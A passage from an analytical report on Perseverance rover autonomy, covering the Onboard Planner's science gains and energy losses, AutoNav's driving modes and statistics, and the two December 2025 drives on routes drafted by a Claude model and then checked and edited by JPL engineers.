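| September 25, 2025 | 384 | 656 | 11,864 | 17.4 km | 8 |
| December 2025 | More than 400 | More than 700 | More than 12,000 | More than 20 km | More than 10 |

The planner controlled the rover's schedule on more than nine in ten of the about 700 sols between the handover and September 25, 2025. It had become the normal way to run the rover, as CASPER had on Earth Observing One, a far cheaper and simpler spacecraft.

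On sol 1215, during a three-sol plan under the Onboard Planner, the rover drilled a sample called Sapphire Canyon from a rock that may preserve traces of ancient microbial life. Chien lists this among discoveries made under the planner. People had chosen the rock and written the drilling commands, so the example shows that the mission trusted the planner with its most valuable work, but it is little evidence of whether master sequences would have missed the sample.

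### How much more science

Chien's best-defined estimate of the gain comes from optional activities. He counted informally from sol 1319 and found that 96% of them ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the number of activities the team had planned directly.

This percentage counts a short sky movie and a long drilling operation equally. It may also overstate the planner's contribution, because operators could have fit some of the same observations into a master sequence by cutting something else. But it leaves out what Chien considers the more valuable effect. When the rover finishes a sol with more charge, the team can avoid "recharge" sols for refilling the battery, so a campaign that depends on many steps in a row ends sooner. He does not say how many recharge sols the mission has avoided.

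Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (October 2026) reported a paper's finding that the software had raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%. That is plausible given Chien's 7.7%, since saved recharge sols could account for the difference, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Productivity could mean the number of observations, the hours spent on science, or the sols needed to finish a campaign. Any such figure also depends on an estimate of what the rover would have done under master sequences.

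Chien and colleagues, who helped build the planner, wrote the next day that it had reduced the rover's idle time "significantly". The rover often spends the time it saves asleep, so less idle time does not necessarily mean more science.

### The planning shift

With the new system, the planning shift was averaging six and a half hours by early 2025, an hour and a half over the five-hour target.

Operators now have to express what they want as constraints, check the forecast and look for plans that could fail on a cold morning. Scientists still have to look at new data and agree on what to do.

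### How saved energy gets lost

In 2020, before the landing, Agrawal and colleagues predicted that an onboard planner would let scientists estimate activity durations less cautiously, because the rover could adjust when one ran long. Simple Planner did reduce the margins around individual activities. But energy forecasts made on the ground were still too pessimistic in 2025, and the rover could not always use what it had saved.

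A hypothetical sol shows why. The battery must stay above 40%, and the rover will gain 50 points of charge while it sleeps overnight.

| | Ground forecast | What happens on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest charge during the sol | 45% | 60% |
| Charge gained overnight | 50 points | 40 points, and then the battery is full |
| Charge next morning | 95% | 100% |

The operators see only five points above the minimum, so they add no more work, but the rover actually has 20. Because it starts the night with more charge than they expected, its battery fills before morning and 10 points of possible charge go unused. The operators could have planned work that used 10 more points of charge, and the rover would still have woken with a full battery.

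The planner keeps the computer awake to stop the battery from charging past its limit of 99.999%, so the rover does not have to burn off the surplus in resistors. This drains the battery below full, so the rover loses more than the surplus. Waldram therefore multiplies the charging rate by the time spent avoiding overcharge to get a minimum estimate of the waste. If the battery could have gained 5 percentage points an hour and the rover held it back for two hours, the loss is at least 10 points.

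The rover's software cannot fix this alone, because it can run only the activities people send. Waldram suggests three remedies. The team can reconcile its power models so that operators see more of the energy actually available. It can send more optional activities so that the rover can use surplus energy nobody predicted. It can also let the battery drain further during the sol so that it takes longer to recharge at night, but this leaves the rover with less in reserve if the next sol goes badly.

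## Planning Perseverance's drives

The Onboard Planner schedules Perseverance's drives, but the mission's drivers on Earth, called rover planners, choose the route. They mark it with waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. Software on the rover called AutoNav then finds a way from one waypoint to the next. In December 2025, the mission used an AI model to draft the waypoints for two drives.

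### Between the waypoints

As the rover drives, its cameras photograph the ground ahead and AutoNav builds a height map from the images. It then compares 1,694 paths, each covering about the next six meters. *MLNav* (2022), a proposal for improving AutoNav, describes each path as one of 14 turns on the spot followed by two three-meter arcs, each with one of 11 curvatures (14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694).

AutoNav ranks possible paths by factors such as travel time and roughness, then runs a slow collision check on only the best few. The rover's processor is about as powerful as a home computer from the late 1990s, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), so it could not check every path while driving.

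Rover planners restrict AutoNav's choices in advance. They mark "keep-out zones" that the rover must avoid, and they limit how far it may tilt. In a "keep-in zone", the restriction works the other way, and AutoNav may pick only routes inside it, as NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* explains. Planners also choose a driving mode for each stretch. Maimone, Verma and colleagues, in *Roving on the Edge*, give the distance driven in each mode up to December 11, 2025:

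| Mode | Who picks the path | What the rover does about an obstacle on its map | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | AutoNav | Drives around it | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Rover planners | Stops | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Rover planners | Ignores the map | 23.4% |

(The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%.)

### What "90% autonomous" means

On October 11, 2026, Perseverance reached 45.22 kilometers, breaking Opportunity's record of 45.16 for the longest distance driven on another world. Perseverance took five and a half years to drive that far, and Opportunity took almost 15. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) gives much of the credit to AutoNav and reports that the rover had used it "to evaluate the terrain" for more than 90% of the distance, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity.

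AutoNav picked the path for only about three-quarters of the distance. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) break down JPL's 91% figure in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*. By September 2024, the rover had covered 75.1% of its distance in "avoid all" mode, 0.6% in "guarded" mode, and 15.3% on paths drawn by people while AutoNav's mapping ran but did not affect the steering. JPL's wording is accurate but easy to misread as meaning that the rover steered itself for 91% of the distance.

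### When AutoNav finds no path

If none of the paths is acceptable, AutoNav stops the rover and reports that it has no path. The team usually treats this as a success, because the rover has avoided an obstacle nobody knew about. But from March 20 to May 24, 2024, Perseverance was in rocky, sloping terrain where AutoNav could not drive. Rover planners took over the steering and sent the rover only as far as they could see was safe in its images. Their 35 drives averaged 43 meters per sol, compared with 130 for AutoNav drives.

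Part of the trouble was a human-set limit that kept AutoNav off slopes steeper than 16 degrees. The limit was based on how badly a test rover had performed in pure sand. The team later raised it and changed the software, and Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes above 20 degrees with autonomous navigation. Unlike MAPGEN's operators, who could not switch off a rule that was too strict, Perseverance's planners could choose another driving mode.

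Planners could also override some of the rover's protections. The rover tracks its movement by comparing successive images, but in late 2024 it reached ground so featureless that the comparison kept failing, and fault protection ended two drives. For the next drive, planners disabled that protection and required only one successful comparison every 20 meters. They chose that distance because the rover's design specifications indicated that it could still free itself after turning its wheels that far without moving forward. The ground was also firm, and the drive succeeded.

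People misjudge terrain too. Planners expected a slope called Summerland Trail to be easy to drive because it looked like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed. The soil was much looser than it looked, and the rover slipped so much that many drives stopped early. Planners eventually got the rover up the slope by steering toward exposed rocks and trying other techniques, such as driving backward across the slope.

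### Two routes drafted by Claude

The two test drives took place on December 8 and 10, 2025, on the rim of Jezero Crater. The model was one of Anthropic's Claude models, which can interpret images and write code. The account below draws on JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, which gives more detail about the drafting and editing.

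1. JPL engineers collected data and lessons from years of driving the rover and gave them to Claude through Claude Code, a tool for programmers.
2. Claude analyzed images from HiRISE, a camera on a Mars orbiter, along with data on the steepness of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-meter segments into a route, criticized its own draft and revised the waypoints. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the format JPL uses for its rovers.
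4. The engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the measurements the rover would be expected to report. They were checking that the commands worked with the flight software and looking for hazards along the route.
5. They reviewed the route and edited it.
6. They sent the commands to Mars.
7. AutoNav chose the rover's path between the waypoints.

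Anthropic describes the edits as minor and gives one example. The route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the rover planners divided that part of the route more finely. This is a predictable weakness of planning from orbital images, because HiRISE's resolution is at best about 25 centimeters per pixel.

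The rover drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10. NASA published a map of the second drive with seven waypoints, and the rover's track follows the planned route closely. The two should not match exactly, because AutoNav was free to go around obstacles within its keep-in zones. Rover planners can study AutoNav's choices afterward in an animation of the paths it considered at each moment. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows this animation for the second drive.

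### How much people did

People assembled the material Claude worked from and changed its route before sending it to the rover, so the statement in JPL's release that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" can be true only of the first draft. According to NASA's caption to the map, rover planners also set the first stretch of the December 10 drive themselves, using images the rover had taken of the ground ahead.

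The release also says that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says Claude had not seen the ground-level images. Anthropic's account is more believable, because a company promoting its model had little reason to invent a limitation. Its admission that people edited the route is believable for the same reason.

Some press coverage claimed more for the model than NASA did. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) describes the route as "planned and executed entirely by" the model, though it also mentions manual changes before uplink. The model had no part in carrying out the drives. AutoNav steered the rover, as it had on most earlier drives.

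Claude drafted the route, people corrected and approved it, and AutoNav worked out the details on Mars within any limits people set. People no longer wrote the first draft, which matters because a first draft can influence what its reviewers consider.

### What two drives can show

The test showed that a general-purpose AI model could draft a route good enough for JPL to send to Mars after ordinary checks and small corrections. Route planning requires judgment about terrain, and JPL had previously left it to trained specialists.

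Two successful drives are very little evidence of how often the method would fail. Even if one in five such drives went wrong, there would be a 64% chance that the first two went well. The two drives made up only about 1% of the distance Perseverance had covered by October 2026, and the team had chosen when and where to try the method.

The drives also succeeded partly because of the safeguards. AutoNav might have steered the rover around a rock that a poorly placed waypoint had led it toward, and the planners' edits might have prevented a problem in the sand. To judge Claude's contribution, researchers would need its unedited routes, a count of the changes people made, and routes that rover planners had drawn independently for the same ground. They could make this comparison on past drives without risk to the rover, because the mission has years of orbital images and records of where the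 rover slipped or stopped.

The claim about time has even less support. Anthropic writes that engineers estimate the method "will cut the route-planning time in half", but it gives no measured times or number of routes to support this forecast. JPL's release does not include the figure, and *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) repeats it as an estimate.

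Halving route-planning time is plausible if drawing waypoints is slow and checking them is quick. But the time people spend preparing the model's material and reviewing its output reduces the saving. Like MAPGEN's operators, a rover planner may find it hard to defend a plan that arrives complete, and working out why Claude avoided one patch of ground and crossed another could use up much of the time saved. Route planning is also only one part of the planning shift, so halving it would leave the rest of the shift as long as before.

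There is no known public report of another drive on a route drafted by AI. Maimone and colleagues include both December drives in their mileage totals but do not mention how the team planned them. In August 2026, Loupia wrote in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes, which may refer to the December drives. JPL's October 2026 article on the distance record still describes the waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth". The mission may have used the method again without announcing it, but the evidence suggests it had not become routine.

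### Checking a learned model

MAPGEN and the Onboard Planner enforce constraints that people have written down. Claude learned from examples, so the way it produces a route does not guarantee that the route obeys a rule, even one the engineers included in its instructions. Its explanation of a route may be useful, but it does not prove that the route is safe, so a person or another program has to check the route.

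The same is true of a human rover planner, who can also overlook a rule or misread a slope. JPL already had procedures for checking routes drawn by people, which made it easier to try the model. Each check has gaps:

| Check | Problems it can catch | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Faulty commands, and hazards in its terrain data | Hazards missing from that data |
| Review by rover planners | Hazards visible in images, such as the ripples beside the corridor | Loose soil that looks firm, and ground outside the rover's view |
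| AutoNav | Rocks and slopes on its height map | Soft ground with a safe shape |

All three can miss soft ground, which trapped the Spirit rover for good in 2009. Perseverance also measures how much its wheels slip and stops if the slip exceeds a limit, but by then it is already on the soft ground. Simulating more variables does not solve this problem, because half a million correct predictions about the rover can all depend on the same mistaken assumption about the soil.

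Learned models might also help to fill this gap. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, trained one on images and slip measurements from about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving. The model estimates from an image how much the wheels would slip, and treats ground as risky if its prediction is uncertain. The researchers added these estimates to AutoNav's hazard map and left its path search unchanged. They tested the combination on a rover on Earth, with the model running on a separate, more powerful computer.

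A learned model can also be used where its mistakes waste time but do not endanger the rover. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) proposed using such a model to sort AutoNav's candidate paths before the collision check. If the model ranked a dangerous path first, the check would still reject it. In *MLNav*'s simulations of difficult terrain, learned ranking reduced the number of collision checks by 25%. No comparable check exists for a whole route drafted from orbital images, because nobody can write down everything that makes ground safe to cross.

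Another option is to let conventional software choose the route and use a language model only to explain it. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an assistant for a simulated Moon rover. Scientists can ask it to rerun the planner with a different start time or order of stops, but it cannot overrule the planner. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answering and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, 90.9% of the answers were faithful to the planner's output, compared with 26.7% when the model had no tools or documents. When the two models swapped roles, the score for the full system fell to 65.3%. The test cannot distinguish worse answers from a stricter judge. Either way, a scientist using the explanation to approve a route would still need to check it against the planner's numbers.
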